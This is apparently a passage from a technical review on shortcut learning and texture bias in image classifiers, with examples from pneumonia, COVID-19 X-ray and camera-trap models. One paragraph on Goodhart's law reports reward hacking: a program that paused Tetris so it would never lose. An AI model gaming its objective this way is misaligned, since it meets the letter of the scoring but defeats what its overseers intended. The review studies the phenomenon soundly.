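Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of answers based on shape but left the network slightly less robust than the standard one. Training on the blended images produced the most robust network, though it gave few answers based on shape. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles in the training images makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

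They counted shape answers instead of using the usual ratio, which affects the ranking. Calculated from the counts in the table, the ratio is 94% for stylised photographs, 75% for edge maps and 63% for the blend. The conclusion still holds, because the edge-map network is no more robust than the standard one, whose ratio is 22%. They used only a hundred test images, but extended the findings to 200 categories and larger networks, including ResNet-50.

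This experiment refutes the claim that more shape bias brings more robustness, but some other use of shape might still help. Noise and blur break up thin contours as well as textures, so a network that has learned from fine edge lines may handle them poorly. A network that used an object's overall shape might do better.

Another experiment supports the idea that standard networks already have useful features. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs, froze its filters, and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift each filter's output. Retraining these on stylised images raised the network's shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Retraining them on blurred images raised its accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Because the network was retrained on the same kind of damage it was tested on, the second result isn't a fair measure of robustness, but it shows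 how much a standard network can do without learning new filters.

### Adversarial examples and edges

In Kim and colleagues' tests, training a network on adversarial examples raised its shape bias but made it less sensitive to both shape and texture.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) compare the drawbacks of several training methods. Their own method uses an event camera, whose pixels record only changes in brightness. As the camera moves, edges produce a strong signal and uniform areas produce none. They used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs as a teacher. The student, a ResNet-34, learned from ordinary photographs, using both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities as targets. Learning from a teacher's probabilities is called distillation. For comparison, they also used a teacher trained on computer-drawn edge maps.

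| Training of ResNet-34 | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches | Altered hues | Accuracy lost to fine noise | Average on 19 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 23.7% | 61.8% | 29.6 points | 73.5% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 28.1% | 65.4% | 12.2 points | 75.1% |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1% | 27.9% | 66.1% | 35.5 points | 73.7% |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 21.3% | 50.6% | 1.5 points | 71.7% |
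| Added noise | 74.4% | 25.4% | 62.6% | 16.2 points | 72.7% |
| Photographs and stylised images | 72.2% | 30.8% | 62.3% | 10.3 points | 72.6% |

Adversarial training worked best against fine noise, but it lowered the ImageNet score by nearly 8 points and did worse than standard training on sketches and altered hues. It seems to make a network ignore small pixel changes without necessarily making it better at recognising shapes.

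The event-camera teacher raised shape bias from 21% to about 38%, compared with 27% for the edge-map teacher. Kihara and colleagues stress that it alone improved all four of the other measures in the table, but three of those measure behaviour they had already found in this network, which makes the result less impressive. Stylised training did better on sketches and lost less accuracy, and adding noise improved three of the measures and slightly raised the ImageNet score.

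With a stronger modern training procedure, the method's gain on sketches fell from 4.4 points to 2.0, and the drop in ImageNet accuracy grew from 4.2 points to 5.1. The main experiments used a fairly small network, and all the networks tested were convolutional. In the two largest, distillation often reduced resistance to adversarial examples.

### Guidance from text and from human attention

Category labels don't include information about how categories are related. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tried to add this information using a language model, which converts a written description of each category into a list of numbers. In the explicit version of the method, training penalises the vision network if similarities between its features for pairs of images don't match similarities between the descriptions of their categories. Features for a tabby and a Persian cat should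 then be closer together than those for a tabby and a truck.

The networks that shifted towards shape on the conflict images also became more accurate. On TinyImageNet, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6%. The same networks improved from 10.6% to 15.0% on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, although some of that gain would be expected from their higher accuracy on ordinary images. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, a ResNet-50 gained 9 points but a vision transformer gained only 1.4. None of the experiments used the full 1,000 categories, so the effect there is unknown.

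Guidance did less to reduce the networks' reliance on backgrounds. In one test, the training images mostly showed waterbirds on water and land birds on land. The standard network recognised only 12.5% of waterbirds placed on land, and the guided networks recognised 18–20%.

The "harmonised" training of Fel and colleagues uses people more directly. It adds a penalty when the parts of an image that affect the network's output differ from the parts that people selected as useful, and it avoids the usual loss of ImageNet accuracy. A better match to the human maps is weak evidence by itself that a network uses the features people use, since the training rewards that match. Linsley and colleagues found that harmonised networks also predicted recordings from monkey neurons better, which is more informative because the training didn't use those recordings. Even so, the human maps show only where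 the useful features are, so a network that learns to use a cat's face may use the outline of the ears or the fur between them.

### Training that imitates infant vision

A newborn's vision is blurred, with little colour and poor sensitivity to contrast, and takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would benefit from a similar progression in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule for degrading training images. The images start out blurred, nearly grey and low in detail, and gradually become normal. The researchers always tested the networks on full-quality images.

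To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, a program splits each image into its wave patterns and deletes the weak ones. At age *t* in months, it removes every wave whose power is below

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* and *λ* are settings the researchers choose. With *β* at 0.0001 and $C_t$ at 0, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the program keeps the whole image.

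Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and used three of them on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Standard training gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version chosen for accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version chosen for shape bias reached 90%, which is within the human range, and came close to human levels after training on ImageNet as well.

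Changing contrast mattered most. Networks trained with only that part of the schedule had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for those trained with only changing blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strong waves in an image carry an object's overall structure, while weak waves, even broad ones, mostly carry texture. The network also gave fewer shape answers when they shuffled the order of the stages.

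Robustness also improved. Under the most severe noise, blur and bad weather, accuracy was about twice that of standard training. The gain on blur is unsurprising because the training images were blurred, but training included no noise or snow. Accuracy under one standard adversarial attack rose from 11% to 39%, though the attack changed each pixel by at most a thousandth of the brightness range. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports greater robustness to image damage in networks trained without labels on videos whose colour, sharpness and movement imitated an infant's experience.

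### When shape bias becomes the target

Researchers devised the shape bias measure to find out which cue a network follows. When they use it to choose between training methods, a method can score well by changing the network's answers to conflict images without improving its recognition of whole objects.

Stylised training produced one of the highest shape biases of any method, but Doshi and colleagues found that it had little or no effect on the configural shape score, which measures whether a network can tell apart two objects made of the same pieces. This may be because, as BagNet-33's results suggest, a network can learn to rely on parts such as ears and wheel rims in both stylised and cue-conflict images without learning how the parts fit together.

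Lu and colleagues found the same weakness using IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form a large shape, such as a cat made up of the buildings of a medieval village. A standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised images named it in 14.3%. The stylised network's features still grouped the pictures mainly by scene. The developmental network with the highest shape bias named the hidden shape in 36.2%.

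That network was chosen for its shape bias, but it also did much better on a test that wasn't used to choose it. A network with a high shape bias can therefore also make better use of overall shape, though a high shape bias doesn't guarantee this. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the training may suit this test particularly well. People can often find such hidden shapes by squinting, which removes fine detail that the early training images also lacked. The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues would be a useful second check, because blurring them doesn't remove the need to combine their pieces.

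The comparison with chatbots is weaker. GPT-4o named 15.2% of the hidden shapes and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash named 21.2%. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly asked these models to spot the shape, but in the instructions they list, they only ask for one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A model that detected both the village and the cat could reasonably have named something in the village.

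Someone who chooses a network by shape bias alone can also end up with the worse one. They would choose adversarial training over colour distortion, although colour distortion improved accuracy on sketches without reducing it on ImageNet, and adversarial training reduced accuracy on both.

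## Theory: why training for accuracy favours some cues, and whether this is Goodhart's law

Networks can learn to use shape more when researchers change the training images or how they crop them. A case simple enough to work out by hand helps explain why networks rely so much on other cues under standard training.

### Two cues on paper

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a benchmark has two equally common classes, cats and elephants. Texture indicates the right class in 95% of images and shape in 90%, and within each class the two cues are wrong independently.

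| Texture | Shape | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 9.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% |

When the cues disagree, texture is right about twice as often as shape. The most accurate rule therefore follows texture every time and scores 95%. A classifier that also measured shape would give the same answers, so it would be no more accurate.

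Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss rather than maximising accuracy directly. For each image, this loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A classifier that uses only texture does best by always giving 95% to the class that texture indicates, for an average loss of 0.20. One that uses both cues can give that class 99.4% when shape agrees and 68% when shape disagrees, which cuts the average loss to 0.12. The usual loss therefore favours learning shape, even though using shape never changes the classifier's top-ranked class.

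If each animal's texture came from a class picked at random, the texture rule would fall to 50%, while a rule based on shape would still score 90%. The classifier that learned both cues would also fall to 50%, because it gives texture more weight in every conflict. If the animals had no texture at all, the same classifier could use shape and score 90%. A network can therefore fail on cue-conflict images even if it has learned shape. This fits the finding of Hermann, Chen and Kornblith that a standard ResNet-50 encodes much more shape information than its answers reflect.

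Shape can also improve accuracy when there are more cues. Suppose the background is a third independent cue and is right on 80% of images. Texture and background together still score 95%, but adding shape raises this to 96.7%, because shape and background together can now override a misleading texture. ImageNet photographs contain many cues, so using shape probably improves the score there, though by less than its usefulness to people might suggest.

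### Rules with the same score

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which images they work on. Many rules fit the training images, fewer also work on new images from the same source, and even fewer also work on images from a different source. Shortcuts are rules that work on new images from the same source but fail when the source changes.

A network can learn a shortcut only if the training images offer one, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass. Whether it does also depends on the network's design, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights. For example, the small network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position had no convolutional filters, and a convolutional design would have prevented this. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the two-cue example, this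 would happen only if texture predicted the label almost perfectly. If texture were right on every training image, a classifier could bring the loss close to zero by becoming more confident in texture, and learning shape would barely reduce it further.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another way training can produce a poor rule. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could produce many different classifiers with about the same accuracy on new images from the same source. This would be true of the two-cue example if texture and shape were each right on 90% of images. Either rule would then score 90%, and the random starting weights could determine which one a network learned. In the example as given, the most accurate rule is the one that fails when texture changes, so every well-trained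 network should have the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the starting weights. The copies' accuracy was 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 points. They still concluded that this accuracy left a lot of uncertainty about how a copy would perform under distribution shift. They also analysed a simplified network mathematically. For any trained version, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but had little effect on another version with the same error on unshifted inputs.

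Underspecification is unlikely to be the main source of texture bias. All four ImageNet networks in the original cue-conflict experiment favoured texture, and if the preference were due to chance, some should have favoured shape. Underspecification better explains differences between networks with the same score, such as how accurately each classifies images with a particular kind of damage.

### Simple cues

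Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can follow the less predictive of two cues if that cue is simpler. Neither the two-cue example nor underspecification explains this. They measure a cue's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes. A simple cue needs only one cut, because low values indicate one class and high values the other. In a complex cue, the classes alternate in bands along the scale, so a cue with seven bands needs six cuts.

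In one experiment, the data had a single simple cue that was right 95% of the time and many complex, seven-band cues that were each right 100% of the time. Small networks trained on these data reached 94–95% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the simple cue's values among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, and further tests showed that the networks weren't using the complex cues at all. Yet when the simple cue was missing from the training data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

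Standard image networks behaved similarly on pictures that had a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. Zeros were always paired with cars, and ones with trucks. ResNet-50 and three other networks used only the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks solved the problem on the researchers' artificial data.

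Shah and colleagues suggest that in real photographs colour and texture are simple cues and shape is a complex one, but they didn't measure this, and it would be hard to do. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that demonstrations of simplicity bias use partly artificial data because there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature. There is also evidence against Shah and colleagues' suggestion. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained networks on large letters made of small ones, the networks learned the large letters at least as well as the small ones. The extreme form of the bias, in which a network learns nothing about the more complex cue, doesn't describe ResNet-50, which was about equally sensitive to shape and texture in tests by Kim and colleagues.

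Simplicity bias, if it affects ImageNet networks, differs from the two-cue example because it can lower accuracy on the benchmark itself. The small networks lost 5 points of benchmark accuracy by using the simple cue. Researchers who chose between training methods by accuracy would therefore tend to select against such a bias, whereas in the two-cue example they would have no reason to prefer a network that used shape.

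### Conspicuous cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the class, from its *availability*, how easily a network can pick it up. They generated each example from two hidden numbers, each of which tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. They multiplied each number by its own amplification factor and mixed the results into a list of 100 inputs. A larger factor made a cue more available without making it more predictive.

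The researchers then compared how much a trained network used each cue with how much the best possible classifier would. In one test, one cue was right 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the less reliable cue was amplified 64 times as much. Networks relied on the less reliable cue more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks did so even more. Networks that could only compute weighted sums had almost none of this bias. It appeared when the researchers added a standard nonlinear step, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

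Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for a network with one very wide layer of ReLU units. Such a network should be more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

where *a* is a cue's amplification and *μ* measures how well the cue separates the classes. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. The less reliable cue should therefore dominate once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the other. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the derivation uses several approximations and the difference between the cues appears only in a ninth-order term. The theory gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size.

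In images, a cue can be more available because it covers more pixels. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was much larger, the network favoured its colour even when the square's colour was more reliable. This effect of size could help explain texture bias, since fur covers most of a cat while its outline is a thin line. The effect also fits the results of Tartaglini and colleagues, whose networks classified more by shape as the texture in the background faded.

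Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in more natural pictures of waterbirds and land birds. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds in unusual settings. This improvement is stronger evidence that availability matters than the reliance alone, because inferring that a cue is available from the fact that networks use it would be circular.

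Availability may be hard to measure separately from predictivity in ordinary photographs. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

### Features that people can't see

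The theories so far deal with cues that a person could name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether images also contain useful patterns that people can't see. They treat a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

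$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] > 0$$

A useful feature is *robust* if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each image, and *non-robust* if it does not.

To test whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify images, the researchers altered an entire training set. For example, they changed the pixels in a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog, with the wrong label. They trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

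| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories. In the last row, every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned to recognise dogs by the features people see would then call ordinary dogs cats, so using those features would lower its score. The network trained this way still did far better than guessing.

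The small changes must therefore contain patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Nothing in the labels makes an ear a better feature than an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also obtained good test accuracy by training on images that seem mislabelled.

There are two main objections. Gabriel Goh found that some information from robust features leaks into the randomly labelled images, which could account for a small part of that result. Leakage is less likely to explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images. So some adversarial examples, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls "adversarial bugs", exploit only the quirks of one network. Ilyas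 and colleagues claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and accept that there may be others.

The experiment shows that a network can learn non-robust features even when more visible features are present, but not how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from them. If non-robust features are mostly fine detail that looks like noise to a person, the survey by Gavrikov and Keuper suggests that ordinary networks don't depend mainly on them. But removing texture bias would not be enough to make a network use the same features as people, because some predictive features are neither shape nor texture as people would recognise them.

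### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These theories explain how a network can score well without using the intended cues, but Goodhart's law also requires that pursuing the score weakens its link with what people wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here the proxy is ImageNet accuracy, and the goal is to recognise objects in any kind of picture where people can recognise them. Training optimises the proxy by adjusting a network's weights, and researchers optimise it by keeping the designs that score best.

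In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. Suppose the standard deviation across networks is 4 points for true ability and 2 points for noise. Networks that score 10 points above average will then average only 8 points above it in true ability. This happens with any imperfect measure, including ImageNet accuracy, but luck with particular validation images seems to matter little, since rankings hardly changed on ImageNetV2. The "noise" could also include points a network gains from sofas and anglers' fingers, which would widen the gap between score and ability, but a higher score would still indicate greater ability. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this classification, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about and makes the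 concept very broad.

The *extremal* variant occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate. This variant would fit the reported declines in human likeness among the most accurate networks, but human likeness is a different goal from recognising objects, and accuracy on most of the newly collected test sets has continued to rise with ImageNet accuracy.

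El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the version that applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. For recognising photographs, the evidence doesn't yet support even the weak version. The declines in human likeness would be an example of the strong version if selection for accuracy caused them, but the surveys can't establish that it did.

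In the *causal* variant of Goodhart's law, someone acts to raise the proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. Random cropping may be an example. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that it raised ImageNet accuracy and lowered shape bias, though it seemed to do little harm to sketch recognition. Shape bias is a clearer example of such a proxy, because adversarial training raises it without making networks better at recognising shapes.

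The *adversarial* variant, which is unrelated to adversarial examples, requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Researchers who want to top a leaderboard could be such agents if the organisers want better vision. They would have an incentive to tune their classifiers to the validation images, but the stable rankings on ImageNetV2 suggest that this had little effect. The classifier isn't such an agent, because training adjusts its weights by calculation and it has no goals of its own.

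This also limits a comparison with AI safety. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses Goodhart's law alongside specification gaming, in which an AI system follows the letter of its instructions but not the intent. Geirhos and colleagues draw a similar parallel between shortcuts and reward hacking, citing a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. In both cases, the stated criterion allowed a solution that people didn't want. But the Tetris program failed at the task on which it was scored, since it wasn't really playing, while a classifier that recognises a cat by its fur labels the benchmark image correctly and fails only on other images. The program's actions also changed the course of the game, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next image.

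### A benchmark that never required shape

The alternative diagnosis is that ImageNet never tested whether classifiers could recognise objects by shape alone. Its makers rejected drawings and collected photographs in which shape, texture and background usually point to the same answer. On this view, the problem would be one of construct validity, because the link between the score and the broader ability was weak from the beginning, and pressure to raise the score didn't weaken it.

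In the two-cue example, the texture rule scores 95% for the first person who trains a classifier, before anyone has competed on the benchmark. The history of ImageNet is similar in some respects. AlexNet, from the early years of the competition, already preferred texture to shape and failed on most sketches. More accurate networks have since tended to have a higher shape bias, although that measure has faults.

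A defender of the Goodhart diagnosis could reasonably reply that training is itself a form of optimisation, so even AlexNet was under pressure. The disagreement is then partly about what "pressure" means. If it includes fitting a network to its training images, almost any failure on a new kind of image could count as a Goodhart effect. It is more informative to ask how the link between accuracy and ability changes as the pressure increases.

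Researchers could test whether this is Goodhart's law by training many networks on the same images, with different designs and settings. They could then pick the most accurate of 10 networks, of 100 and of 1,000, and test each winner on sketches, visual anagrams and silhouettes. If Goodhart's law is at work in more than the regressional sense, performance on these tests should level off or fall as the number of candidates grows. If the benchmark never covered shape, the winners should do about as well as networks picked at random, or improve slowly along with accuracy. Researchers could also run the same tests at intervals during a single network's training, to see whether its ability to use shape rises and then declines while ImageNet accuracy is still improving.

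Another experiment would add images that can be classified only by overall shape to the benchmark, using separate sets for training and scoring. If poor coverage was the problem, networks chosen by the new score should also do better on other tests of shape, even after many rounds of selection. If they improved only on the added images, optimising for the score would be a more likely cause.

Existing surveys can't replace these experiments, because the most accurate networks also differ from earlier ones in their design and training data. For now, poor coverage is the better explanation for the failures on sketches and silhouettes, since early networks had the same failures and these can occur without selection. Goodhart's law remains a possible explanation for the declines in human likeness.

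## Failures in medicine, field use and vision-language models

A benchmark with poor coverage causes practical problems when someone uses a classifier on the kinds of image the benchmark left out. A hospital may want to detect pneumonia on its own X-rays, or a biologist may want to recognise coyotes in images from a newly installed camera. The main studies of these two uses tested research models on images from new places. None of the models was in use for diagnosis or wildlife surveys, so the results show how such systems can fail but aren't evidence that products in use did.

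### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They took a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

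| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images but a much lower one on either hospital's images alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the lungs, has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. This rule is useless on the X-rays from Indiana, where the network's AUC fell to 0.815. The network ranked Indiana's X-rays about as well as those from either training hospital, so its AUC fell only because telling the two hospitals apart no longer raised it.

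To test whether the network used the hospital as a cue, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and was 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the AUC was on images from the training hospitals. It is less certain whether the shortcut also made the network worse at reading lungs, since the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases.

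A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Heat maps showed it used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token wouldn't solve the problem. Training at a single hospital might not solve it either. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

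Networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse when tested at the other, but not when tested in Indiana. The hospitals' labels also differed, which could account for some of the drop in performance. A program labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' written reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

### COVID-19 detectors and their two sources

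Early in the pandemic, many teams took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They had to work from published descriptions because research teams shared directions for making their models but not the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

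DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two sets of X-rays and tested them on the other. One set combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from NIH. The other came from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, which should have reduced the differences between sources. AUCs fell from 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from the training sources to 0.76 and 0.70 on the other set. Simpler networks showed the same gap. A difference in what the labels meant doesn't explain the gap, because it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

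The researchers used three methods to find the cues the networks relied on. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. An image generator that turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones changed the lungs, as the disease does, but also changed the markers and borders. The researchers also edited X-rays by hand. In one example, pasting the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Pasting the negative X-ray's marker onto the positive one lowered the probability only from nearly 100% to about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect as swapping the markers.

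The edits are better evidence than the maps because they test the effect of changing the suspected cue, although the example covers only one pair of X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That estimate is rough because an AUC can't be divided neatly among the cues.

They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could gain accuracy at both by detecting the patient's sex. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube and score well at any hospital, but miss new patients who don't have a tube yet.

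### Animals at new camera sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona studied pictures from camera traps at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained Inception v3 on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. The 15 categories, such as coyotes and birds, were about as common overall at the new sites as at the old ones.

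| Pictures | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. This suggests that the background wasn't the only problem, although a cropped picture keeps a little of it. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary between sites. The experiment doesn't separate these factors, so it is evidence of a failure under distribution shift but not of reliance on any particular cue. The pictures are still used as a test. *WildIng* (2026), a study of shifts between regions, pairs them with pictures from the African savanna.

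Beery and colleagues also give an example from Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Its first label for a photograph of cows in a pasture was "cow", with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its first five labels for either of two photographs of cows by the sea. Three photographs are only an illustration, but they show that the problem also occurred outside research models.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

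Many image systems now start from a general-purpose network trained without category labels, so a shortcut in that network can affect every system built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

In one case, they trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly, but in the web collection it wrongly identified 40% of the people without COVID-19 as having it. To find out why, the researchers used a method that divides the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of regions. PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar partly because both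 had writing on them. The X-rays came from the same two collections as DeGrave and colleagues' first training set, so this isn't independent evidence that the problem is common.

The effects were milder on ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP's features relied on a logo in the corner of some garbage-truck pictures, and adding that logo to every truck picture cut accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. In fish pictures, the features of SimCLR and a similar method responded more to the people than to the fish, much as BagNet used anglers' fingers to identify tench. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and balanced the categories, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 points for the other method. A network trained on labels was generally more stable.

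Kauffmann and colleagues' industrial example is a simple program that finds faulty products by comparing a photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of good ones. In a simulation on a public benchmark, they replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths out jagged edges. The share of faulty products that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. The program had been using fine pixel noise, and without it every product looked more normal. Resetting the alarm threshold might recover some of the loss, but a factory would first have to notice it. Their claim to be the first to find such effects in unsupervised learning is too strong, since *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them, at least in some cases, in every fault detector it examined.

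Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Texture is often a legitimate cue in aerial images, microscope images of tissue and photographs of fabric. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that networks trained on such images depended mostly on broad, gradual changes in brightness, such as shading, although finer patterns were more informative. Removing the broadest of these changes from all images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on images with light artificial fog. Unlike the hospital cue, this one also lowers the benchmark score, so it is closer to the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues demonstrated with artificial data. The team found that large pretrained models can have the same problem.

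### Why the cases don't give a rate

A case report can prove that a failure is possible and, if the researchers alter the suspected cue, show how it happens. It can't show what share of medical or wildlife classifiers have the problem, because researchers choose cases where they expect trouble. External tests have been rare. *CheXpedition* (2020) cites a review in which only 6% of studies of AI for diagnostic imaging had included one. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) found only one among the studies it reviewed, and accuracy in that test fell from 87.68% to 56.16%.

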